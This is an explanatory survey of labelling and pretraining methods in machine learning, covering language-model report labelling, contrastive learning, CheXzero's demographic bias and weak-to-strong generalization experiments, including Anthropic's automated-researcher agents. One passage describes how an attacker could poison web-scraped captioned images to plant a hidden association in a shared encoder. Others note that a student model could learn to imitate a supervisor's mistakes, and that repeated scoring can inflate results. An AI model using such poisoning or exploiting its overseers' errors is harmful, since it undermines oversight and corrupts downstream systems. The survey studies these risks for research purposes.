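Direct labelling has become common for radiology reports. In *CLEAR* (2025), a language model identified conditions that were present 15.8% more accurately on average than the better of two older labellers, one of which was CheXpert's rules. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to check the labels of a public collection of chest CT scans. Its labels for 24,434 reports matched 96.4% of the about 440,000 existing ones, and radiologists then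 reviewed the roughly 16,000 disagreements. This uses their time efficiently but misses labels that are wrong in both sets, so Yamagishi also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports by hand. A majority vote of several language models came closest to these labels.

These comparisons measure how well a model reads a report, so the labels can still differ from what the images show. Few studies measure how this mismatch affects the final image model. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) trained classifiers for arm and hand X-rays on labels from GPT-4o and got competitive results, but did not train any on human labels for comparison.

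A vote among language models also depends on their errors being independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so among more accurate models. Replacing weak labellers with better ones may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to detect by comparing the models' labels. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven language models on 1,000 chest X-ray reports. About 98% of the possible labels were negatives that the models agreed on, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They still caution that errors common to all seven models could go unnoticed.

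Asking one model repeatedly raises the same difficulty. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested estimates of a model's error rate from its repeated judgments. When the judgments had a correlation of 0.25, intervals that ignored the correlation contained the true error rate only about half the time, compared with 93% to 97% for intervals that allowed for it. A separate experiment estimated how common a category was. The average error was 11 percentage points without human labels and about 2 points when people had labelled some of the items.

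## Image models pretrained without labels

In pretraining, a network can learn many features of images through self-supervised learning on a large unlabelled collection. The developers then use a few trusted labels to train a classifier on these features. A hospital that can pay radiologists to label only 500 X-rays could still use the other 100,000 in its archive for pretraining. This helps with a particular disease only if the pretraining task leads the network to pick up signs of that disease.

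### Matching two views of one image

In contrastive learning, the task is to work out which altered pictures came from the same original. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented a version called SimCLR, which works as follows:

1. A program takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each. It crops each copy at random, distorts its colours and blurs it.
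2. An encoder, which is a standard image network, turns each view into a list of numbers called its representation.
3. A small second network, the projection head, turns each representation into a vector z.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that two views of one image get similar vectors and views of different images get dissimilar ones.
5. The developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

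If views i and j come from the same image, the loss for view i is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the views in the batch except i itself. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner for view i from all the other views, so the loss is low when that probability is close to 1.

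A batch of two images gives four views. If τ is 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and of 0.2 and 0 to the two views of the other image, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 1 and lowers the others to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.10. An encoder that gave every view the same vector would have a loss of 1.10, so the other images in the batch keep the network from doing this. In practice, batches are much larger. With 8,192 images, each view has one partner and 16,382 wrong candidates.

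Chen and colleagues tested SimCLR on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They froze a large pretrained encoder and used all of ImageNet's labels to train a simple linear classifier on its representations. The classifier was right 76.5% of the time, the same as a standard network trained on labels from the start. They also fine-tuned the pretrained network with only 1% of the labels, or about 13 per category, which better measures how much pretraining reduces the need for labels. The correct category was then among the network's top five guesses for 85.8% of images. This beat AlexNet, an influential 2012 network trained on 100 times as many labels.

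### Differences the network learns to ignore

A feature that changes between two views of an image can't help the network match them, so training pushes the network to ignore it. Developers therefore deliberately vary the features they want ignored. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour without learning anything about shapes. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why colour distortion matters so much. When they increased the distortion from one eighth to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy in a shorter training run rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. For a network trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

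But some tasks depend on colour. A driving system that had learned to ignore colour would be worse at telling a red light from a green one. Orientation can matter just as much. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that mirroring an image is reasonable for recognising everyday objects but harmful for road signs, because it can reverse a sign's meaning.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They pretrained MoCo, a contrastive model, with and without random rotations among its image alterations. They then trained a linear classifier to detect which of four orientations an image was in. Accuracy was 61.1% without the rotations and 43.3% with them, where guessing would give 25%. The rotations also lowered object recognition accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

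Cropping can hide a small lesion in the same way. If each crop shows a random fifth of a chest X-ray, a small nodule, which may be an early cancer, appears in both crops only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of pairs, detecting the nodule doesn't help match the views. Text has the same problem. If the chatbot's developers made second views of requests by swapping one product name for another, their filter would learn to ignore the only difference between the 100 mixing requests and the harmless garden questions around them.

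A network may not learn a feature even when both views contain it. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) made videos of digits moving across a background photograph and controlled what the two views had in common. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the digit or the type of background.

| What the two views shared | Errors on the digit | Errors on the background |
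|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% |
| Digit, position and background | 88.8% | 56.3% |
| (Network trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% |

There were ten digits and ten types of background, so random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. When the views shared everything, the network learned the background but almost nothing about the digit, because the background was enough to match the views. Similarly, a network might learn little about a nodule that appears in both crops if it can match them by the ribs or the outline of the heart.

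Tian and colleagues describe the ideal views in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If x is the image, y its label, and v₁ and v₂ the two views, the ideal is

I(v₁; v₂) = I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Ideally, the views share everything that the image reveals about the label and nothing else. Sharing less leaves out information that the task needs, while sharing more adds irrelevant detail, which can make a classifier generalise worse. Designing such views therefore requires knowing the task. Tian and colleagues had a program learn its own views of small colour photographs. Without labels, it often removed too much, and the final accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 86.0% when the program could also use 5,000 labels. They conclude that choosing views plays a similar role to choosing training annotations.

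One remedy is to give a model several output spaces. In the model that Xiao and colleagues built, one space ignores every alteration, and each of the others remains sensitive to one, such as rotation. The model recognised orientation with 65.2% accuracy even though its training included rotations. The version that combined the output spaces raised accuracy on photographs of 1,010 species from 36.2% to 46.1%. However, this approach can only preserve differences that the developers thought to list.

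Training does not completely erase information about the features that differ between views. Even the MoCo model trained with rotations did better than chance at detecting them. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that developers routinely distort colours even though bird identification depends on them. If the aim were to ignore colour altogether, they could convert every image to greyscale. The paper concludes that the usual explanation of why these alterations work is incomplete. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) criticises the assumption that views share almost everything a later task needs, and proposes training the network to retain more information about the original image. A nodule may therefore leave some trace in the representation, but a classifier is likely to need more labels to find a faint trace than a strong one.

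### When a few labels are enough

Early theory of contrastive learning assumed that two views of an image were independent given its label. Under this assumption, two crops of one dog photograph would be no more alike than crops of two different dogs, which is clearly false. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaced the assumption with a condition on how views connect.

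They imagine a graph in which every possible view is a point. A link joins two views if both could come from the same original image. Two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can join them. A view of a dog and a view of a cat should almost never have a link. HaoChen and colleagues then use a variant of the contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

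Here f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are views of the same image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image. The first term rewards similar representations for matching views, and the second penalises overlap between the representations of random views. They prove that minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, a classical way of dividing a graph into well-connected groups.

Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only one view of an image. It is small if views from different classes rarely coincide. The second, ρ, measures how well connected the clusters are. If the graph has at most m clusters, then dividing it into m + 1 parts must break one up, and at least one part will have a share ρ or more of its links leading outside it. When the representation has more than 2m dimensions and the encoder can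 reach the minimum of the loss, the best linear classifier has an error of at most roughly

α/ρ²

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If α is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.1, this gives 1%. If ρ is only 0.01, it gives 100%, which guarantees nothing. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and so with the number of clusters.

This is a more flexible version of the cluster assumption. One class can contain several clusters, such as different breeds of dog, but a cluster should not contain several classes. A small nodule breaks this rule, since a crop that leaves it out could just as easily have come from a healthy chest. If nodules are so rare that only one X-ray in 10,000 has one, misclassifying all of those X-rays adds only 0.0001 to α, so the theorem can still guarantee a low average error for a classifier that misses every nodule.

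*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) develops a related approach with tighter bounds. It also provides a measure of how much views overlap, which developers can use to choose between models without using labels. But the two-worlds argument implies that unlabelled images alone can't show whether the overlapping views belong to the same class.

The pretraining task must also be related to the final one. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) analysed a two-step method that learns features from many weak labels, such as hashtags on photographs, and then trains on n trusted labels. They note that self-supervised learning is closely related to this setting. Normally the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/√n. Under their assumptions, it falls almost as fast as 1/n if the number of weak labels grows with n² and the weak task is not too hard to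 learn. With 1,000 trusted labels, 1/√n is about 0.03 and 1/n is 0.001, but the faster rate would require roughly a million weak labels.

Robinson and colleagues relate the pretraining task to the final task through two conditions. First, some representation must both solve the pretraining task and make the trusted label highly predictable. Second, small changes to the features that do no harm on the pretraining task must do little harm on the final task. Finding nodules in X-rays can violate the second condition, because a network whose features lose information about nodules can still match X-rays perfectly well, but a nodule classifier built on those features would be useless.

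Most such guarantees also assume that the images in the final task look like those used in pretraining. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the images differ or the final task includes new classes. It measures the difference by how far a class's average representation moves.

### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao argues that a model trained without labels can still depend heavily on human supervision. Photographers choose what to photograph and how to frame it. They usually centre the subject, and in a web search for "cup", many of the images show the handle on the right. Dataset makers then choose which photographs to keep. ImageNet's photographs follow a list of categories that people drew up, and a network can benefit from that selection without seeing the category names. The training task adds further assumptions.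 Contrastive learning treats two crops of an image as the same thing, which makes sense for a centred dog but less sense for a street scene, where one crop might contain a bus and the other a tree.

Later work that uses pretrained networks inherits these assumptions. Lao examined all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title that appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. A growing share relied on a network pretrained elsewhere, often from one of a few families such as DINO, CLIP and MoCo. A new method may then appear to discover objects by itself when the ability came from the pretrained network.

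Lao also compares networks in the DINO family, which learn from unlabelled images. Their performance on ImageNet improved as the training set grew, as long as the images centred on objects. It dropped when the larger training set included more generic images. Lao attributes the drop to a mismatch between the images and the training task. But ImageNet's photographs centre on objects, so the drop may partly reflect a mismatch between the training images and the test.

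In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) provide evidence that less selective data can work well. They assembled about 1.4 million photographs from a random collection on Flickr, without using search engines or category labels, and removed all pictures of people. They then compared networks pretrained on these images with networks pretrained on ImageNet and similar sets. The new set gave the best results on 8 of 13 frozen-encoder benchmarks in which the test images came from a different dataset than the pretraining images. It did about as well as ImageNet even at finding people's poses, although it contained no pictures of people. ImageNet pretraining still did better when the test also used ImageNet.

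Even so, Asano and colleagues' dataset involved a lot of human judgment. Detection software trained on labelled images filtered out people, and paid annotators then spent three weeks checking the remaining photographs. The dataset's pictures also come mainly from Western countries and Japan, as Flickr's users do. The results therefore weaken the case that pretraining needs carefully chosen objects, but they don't contradict Lao's broader point.

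Lao accepts that some of the assumptions behind label-free learning come from the physical world and shouldn't count as human bias. Two cameras that view the same scene record the same geometry, so a network can learn to estimate depth by making their images consistent. A network can also use motion to separate objects that move independently, and a robot can learn from the effects of its own actions. These signals don't depend on what a photographer found interesting.

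Lao wants researchers to disclose the human choices in their learning systems, though one could object that the distinction makes little difference because every system involves such choices. He agrees that they are unavoidable and often useful. His checklist covers the source of the pretraining data, the rules for selecting it and the alterations that the network learned to ignore. The list of alterations is especially valuable for a safety-critical system because it shows testers where to start looking for failures.

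### Matching chest X-rays with their reports

In medicine, a written report can serve as the second view of an image. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, a model trained on 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, paired with the radiologists' summaries. One encoder processes the image and another processes the text. Training brings each X-ray close to its own report and pushes it away from the other reports in the batch, so the reports don't first have to be turned into labels by people or rules.

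CheXzero can then look for a disease without any further training. The developers give it two short texts, such as "atelectasis" (partial lung collapse) and "no atelectasis", and measure how well each matches the X-ray. If the two scores are s₊ and s₋, the probability of disease is

exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋))

Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero for five conditions on the 500 Stanford studies that earlier work had used to compare models with radiologists. CheXzero's average F1 score was 0.606, compared with 0.619 for three radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. It did significantly better than the radiologists on enlarged hearts and significantly worse on atelectasis. Its average AUC was 0.889, while the best model trained on explicit labels reached 0.931.

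Tiu and colleagues also tested CheXzero on 39,053 hand-labelled X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Of the 57 findings with more than 50 cases, it had an AUC of at least 0.9 on six and at least 0.7 on 38. It did better than a model trained on that hospital's labels in three of eight categories. It was well behind on pneumothorax, at 0.766 against 0.873, and also did worse on lesions, at 0.651 against 0.707. CheXzero may do worse on small lesions because it shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and the researchers suggest using larger images to detect smaller abnormalities.

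CheXzero still needed some explicit labels. Its developers repeatedly used Stanford's labelled validation set to choose training settings, select the ten best saved versions of the model and set a threshold for each disease. Averaging the ten versions raised the F1 score from 0.563 to 0.606. The encoders started from the weights of CLIP, a general model OpenAI had trained on images and text. The comparison with radiologists therefore shows only that a model can do without labelled training examples for each disease.

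The reports limit what CheXzero can learn, just as they limit labels extracted by rules. Tiu and colleagues warn that the model can't be expected to recognise a condition that the reports never mention. It may also do poorly if the reports describe a condition in different words from the prompt. It could also score well on pneumothorax on average while doing poorly on patients without chest drains.

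### Missed disease in some groups of patients

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on underdiagnosis, in which the model judges a sick patient to be healthy. For specific diseases, they compared how often the model missed cases in different demographic groups. For the label "no finding", they compared how often the model wrongly applied it to sick patients in each group.

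On Stanford's test images, CheXzero matched or outperformed radiologists overall on three findings, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the gaps between demographic groups were much larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists. In the Boston data, it gave a false all-clear more often to women, to patients aged 18 to 40 and to Black patients, and the rate was higher still for Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

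The Spanish data showed similar gaps across many findings. Yang and colleagues selected 48 findings with more than 100 cases and an AUC of at least 0.7. For 31 of them, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The most extreme figures should be treated with caution. A gap of 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, for example, came from only 163 images across all ages, so some age groups may have been very small.

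One possible cause is that CheXzero represents patients' demographics, although nobody trained it to. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its representations of 480 X-rays. The classifier identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race from the same images. These results show that CheXzero's representations contain demographic information, but not that CheXzero uses it to diagnose disease.

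The choice of threshold may also contribute. CheXzero tended to raise fewer false alarms in groups where it gave more false all-clears, as would be expected if a single threshold were too high for some groups and too low for others. Disease rates also differed between the groups. Yang and colleagues added the patient's demographics to the prompt, which narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

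The lack of labels alone does not explain CheXzero's bias. Yang and colleagues compared it with a model of almost the same overall accuracy that was trained on explicit labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images, while the other model generally had smaller gaps on the four datasets from elsewhere. Avoiding labels therefore did not remove bias, and its effect on bias depended on where the images came from. Measuring that effect took many labels. Radiologists or other trained doctors labeled about 45,000 of the test images, while software labeled the Boston images from their reports and may have made errors.

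### Robustness, unfamiliar images and poisoned data

Pretraining without labels can make a model more robust to some input changes and less robust to others. Xiao and colleagues compared a network trained on labels with several contrastive ones on 100 ImageNet categories. They tested the same classifiers on damaged images and on photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The last two columns show two versions of their own model, one with random textures among its alterations and one with random rotations.

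| Test images | Trained on labels | MoCo | With textures | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| Noisy | 28.4% | 37.9% | 42.4% | 31.3% |
| Blurred | 47.1% | 38.5% | 39.6% | 33.1% |
| All types of damage | 47.2% | 48.2% | 51.3% | 42.7% |
| Unusual angles and backgrounds | 30.9% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |

MoCo handled noise much better than the network trained on labels but blur much worse, so their averages were close. Training with textures helped most with damaged images, and training with rotations helped most with unusual angles. Developers who know what conditions to expect can choose alterations to match, but a choice that helps in one setting can hurt in another. In medical imaging, the review *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* still lists vulnerability to imaging artefacts as a weakness of large pretrained models.

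Contrastive pretraining may also help a system detect unfamiliar images. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not represent much else, whereas a network trained to distinguish every image from every other must represent more detail. Developers can then flag an image for human review if its representation is far from those of all the training images. This check misses any difference that the network does not represent. For example, it will not flag an object for having a new colour if the network has learned to ignore colour, or a scan for containing a nodule that the network does not represent.

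Training on web data also creates a security risk. Developers gather millions of captioned images that nobody checks one by one, and anyone can publish more. Because the model treats each caption as the correct match for its image, an attacker could try to teach it a false association by publishing many images with the same kind of wrong caption. These errors would not cancel out, because they would all support the same association. If the association depended on an unusual mark in the image, the model could still score well on ordinary test images. A small set of trusted labels would probably not reveal the problem either, because it would be unlikely to include images with the mark. Many systems build on the same few pretrained networks, so a single poisoned encoder could affect every system built on it.

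## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A large pretrained model may already represent the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, much as CheXzero represented patients' age and sex although nobody had trained it to. Labels then only have to indicate which of the differences it represents its developers want it to use. Rough labels, even from a much smaller model, might be enough for that. Researchers who have tried this usually find that the large model becomes more accurate than the small one that labelled its training data, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalization.

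### A small model in place of a human supervisor

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A more capable system might write a million lines of code that no person could check. Its supervisors' labels would then contain mistakes, including some that the system itself could recognise. Researchers can't yet study that situation directly, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in for it at OpenAI. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a large model takes the place of the more capable system:

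1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on trusted labels. This model is the weak supervisor, or teacher, and its predictions on new examples are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune the large model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on trusted labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best that the student could have done.

The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

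PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0. To get a PGR above 0, the student therefore has to fail to match some of the weak labels it is trained on.

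A student can have a high PGR and still fail seriously, because PGR is calculated from average scores. Suppose a small filter classifies 99% of the chatbot's million requests correctly and the ceiling is 100%. A student that gets all 100 mixing requests wrong and everything else right is 99.99% accurate, so its PGR is 0.99. Researchers also need trusted labels for the test examples to calculate any of the three scores.

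### Results with GPT-4 in 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 standard text classification problems, on finding the best move in chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to the problem that motivated the research, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

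| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
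| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

The confidence method adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. It raised the median PGR on text classification from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher labelled data for the largest student. The method is closely related to pseudo-labelling and carries a similar risk of confirmation bias. The chain used for chess, in which each model labels the data for the next larger one, helped only slightly on text classification and not at all on reward modelling. Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR on reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked consistently on all three tasks and concluded that ordinary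 training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

The students partly learned their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on text classification, but developers can't identify the peak without trusted labels. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

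Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher can succeed when the task is already salient to the student, meaning that the student represents it prominently. They tested this by using trusted labels to train simple linear classifiers on the student's internal representations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of the text tasks. When the researchers first fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the classifiers averaged 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on trusted labels. Fine-tuning on faulty labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal representations, even though the student's own outputs were less accurate than the classifiers.

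### How a student can correct its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student trained on wrong labels can still give correct answers. They distinguish two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples where the teacher abstained. Earlier theory of labelling rules explained neither effect. For example, in a simple case where the teacher is wrong on 10% of the examples it labels, a bound from Fu and colleagues' work on the three-rule method guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 36% of them, and it counts every unlabelled example as an error.

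The explanation depends on each example's neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the teacher mislabels one review but correctly labels nine paraphrases of it. A student that treats similar texts alike must give all ten the same label. It disagrees with the teacher on nine texts if it copies the mistake, but on only one if it uses the correct label. Training the student to match the teacher's labels therefore pushes it to correct the mistake.

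For this to work across a whole class, such as all positive reviews, mislabelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours in the same class. Lang and colleagues call this condition expansion and measure it with a number c. Any large enough group of correctly labelled examples that the student classifies correctly must have more than a share c × p of the class's mislabelled examples among its neighbours, where p is the group's share of the class's correctly labelled examples. The student must also be robust, which in the simplest version means giving an example and its neighbours the same label.

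Suppose c is 0.8, the teacher mislabels 10% of a class, and a robust student is right on 99% of the examples the teacher labelled correctly. The neighbours of the examples the student gets right include at least 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, of the mislabelled ones, and the student must be right on these too. Its error rate is then at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21%, or about 3%, compared with the teacher's 10%.

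The theorem puts this in terms of d, the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. If α is the teacher's error rate, a fully robust student that fits the weak labels well enough has an error of at most

d + α(1 − 3c/2)

In the example, d is about 9% and the bound is about 7%. With no expansion, c is 0 and the bound is 19%, the sum of the two error rates. Lang and colleagues prove similar results under a more realistic requirement, that the student gives most examples the same label as most of those examples' neighbours.

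They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and abstained if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder. The table gives the student's worst result in five training runs.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the teacher abstained |
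|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, since measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The student did much better than guessing in both classes on reviews the teacher had skipped.

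Developers could in principle estimate expansion from a finite sample before relying on a weak teacher, but they would need the sample's true labels to compare the examples the teacher got right with those it got wrong. Finding the group with the worst expansion is also computationally hard, so Lang and colleagues used an approximate search that could miss it.

### Mistakes that are easy to learn

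The same teacher can fail completely with a different student. Lang and colleagues describe a student that only counts the words in a review. It can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word a weight of zero. It then matches all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and has learned nothing about the other reviews. Because this student can fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere, it doesn't meet the condition for correcting them.

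The mixing requests create the same problem for a much better student. Suppose a weak filter labels all 100 of them harmless. The dangerous requests most similar to each one are the other 99, which have the same wrong label, and its other neighbours are garden questions correctly labelled harmless. No correctly labelled dangerous request is close enough to correct the mistake, so the student can copy it without penalty. The student may know from its pretraining that the two products give off a gas, but training on these labels doesn't reward it for using that knowledge.

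Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers to test how the kind of error affects the student. Some made random errors, which the student couldn't predict. Others used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. Students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, although the confidence method could help even when they were easy to imitate.

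Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels may make weak supervision look better than it would be with human supervisors. GPT-4's pretraining did not teach it to predict the mistakes of small language models, but a future system trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting a human rater's mistakes. Imitating the rater could then be easier for it than giving the correct answer.

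Burns and colleagues also worry that GPT-4's pretraining text included examples of people solving the test tasks, which would make its abilities easier to bring out. They checked this with images, using labels from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to train a DINO model that had previously learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. A student can therefore outperform its teacher even on a task it hasn't seen before, at least for everyday photographs.

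Labels that are correct but cover only easy cases can fail too. When Burns and colleagues trained models on the true solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A filter trained only on the simpler requests that people can label reliably might show the same pattern.

Theorists have proposed several reasons why a student might not copy all of its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned all the errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and finds that the student fully inherits the teacher's errors in the directions it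 learns and suppresses them in the others. If the teacher lacks a relevant feature, the student can lose information that it would otherwise have learned.

A student that can imitate its teacher doesn't always fail. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher is barely better than a coin flip and the student could reproduce it perfectly. With too few weak labels, the student also guesses. With enough, its accuracy approaches 100%, because the labels together contain a usable signal. The result relies on strong assumptions about the data, including that the true label depends on one of the student's most prominent features. A filter that barely represents the difference between the two garden products and any other pair would not meet that condition.

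### Nine Claude agents on the same problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, as the teacher. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many. They prepared three tasks with two possible answers each, and tested every method both on data like the training data and on data from a different source or of greater difficulty:

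| Task | Training data | Additional test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking computer programs | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The comparison slightly favours the agents, since they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones.

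The researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Their score in that case was almost three times the human baseline but well short of 0.97, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

Many of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident and then on all of them. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the weak labels with contrast-consistent search, which looks for signs of truth in a model's internal representations. A third, with a PGR of 0.78, resembled the label model in Snorkel. It estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example from clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agreed. It combined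 this estimate with the strong model's initial prediction to produce a probability for each label. It then trained the student on these probabilities, used the student's predictions to improve them, and repeated the process.

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to the other tasks, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

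The researchers also tried the method with the 0.78 PGR on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chatbot answers people found helpful. (The summary says they tried the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as this one.) The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Sonnet's initial preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit at that scale, but nobody has yet demonstrated one for these methods.

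### The true labels behind the score

The students trained on weak labels alone, but true labels still guided the search. Wen and colleagues kept the true labels in a scoring program outside the agents' workspaces. The agents could send it predictions as often as they liked, and each time it returned a PGR calculated from the true labels, so the agents could keep the methods that scored well and drop the rest. Supervisors who can't label the examples themselves couldn't build such a scorer.

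Repeated scoring can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 1,000 examples. If the methods' errors are independent, the luckiest method will probably score about 75%. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, that method's apparent PGR would be about 0.7 instead of 0.5. The good results on mathematics suggest that luck explains little of the best method's success, because luck on the chat examples wouldn't carry over to another dataset.

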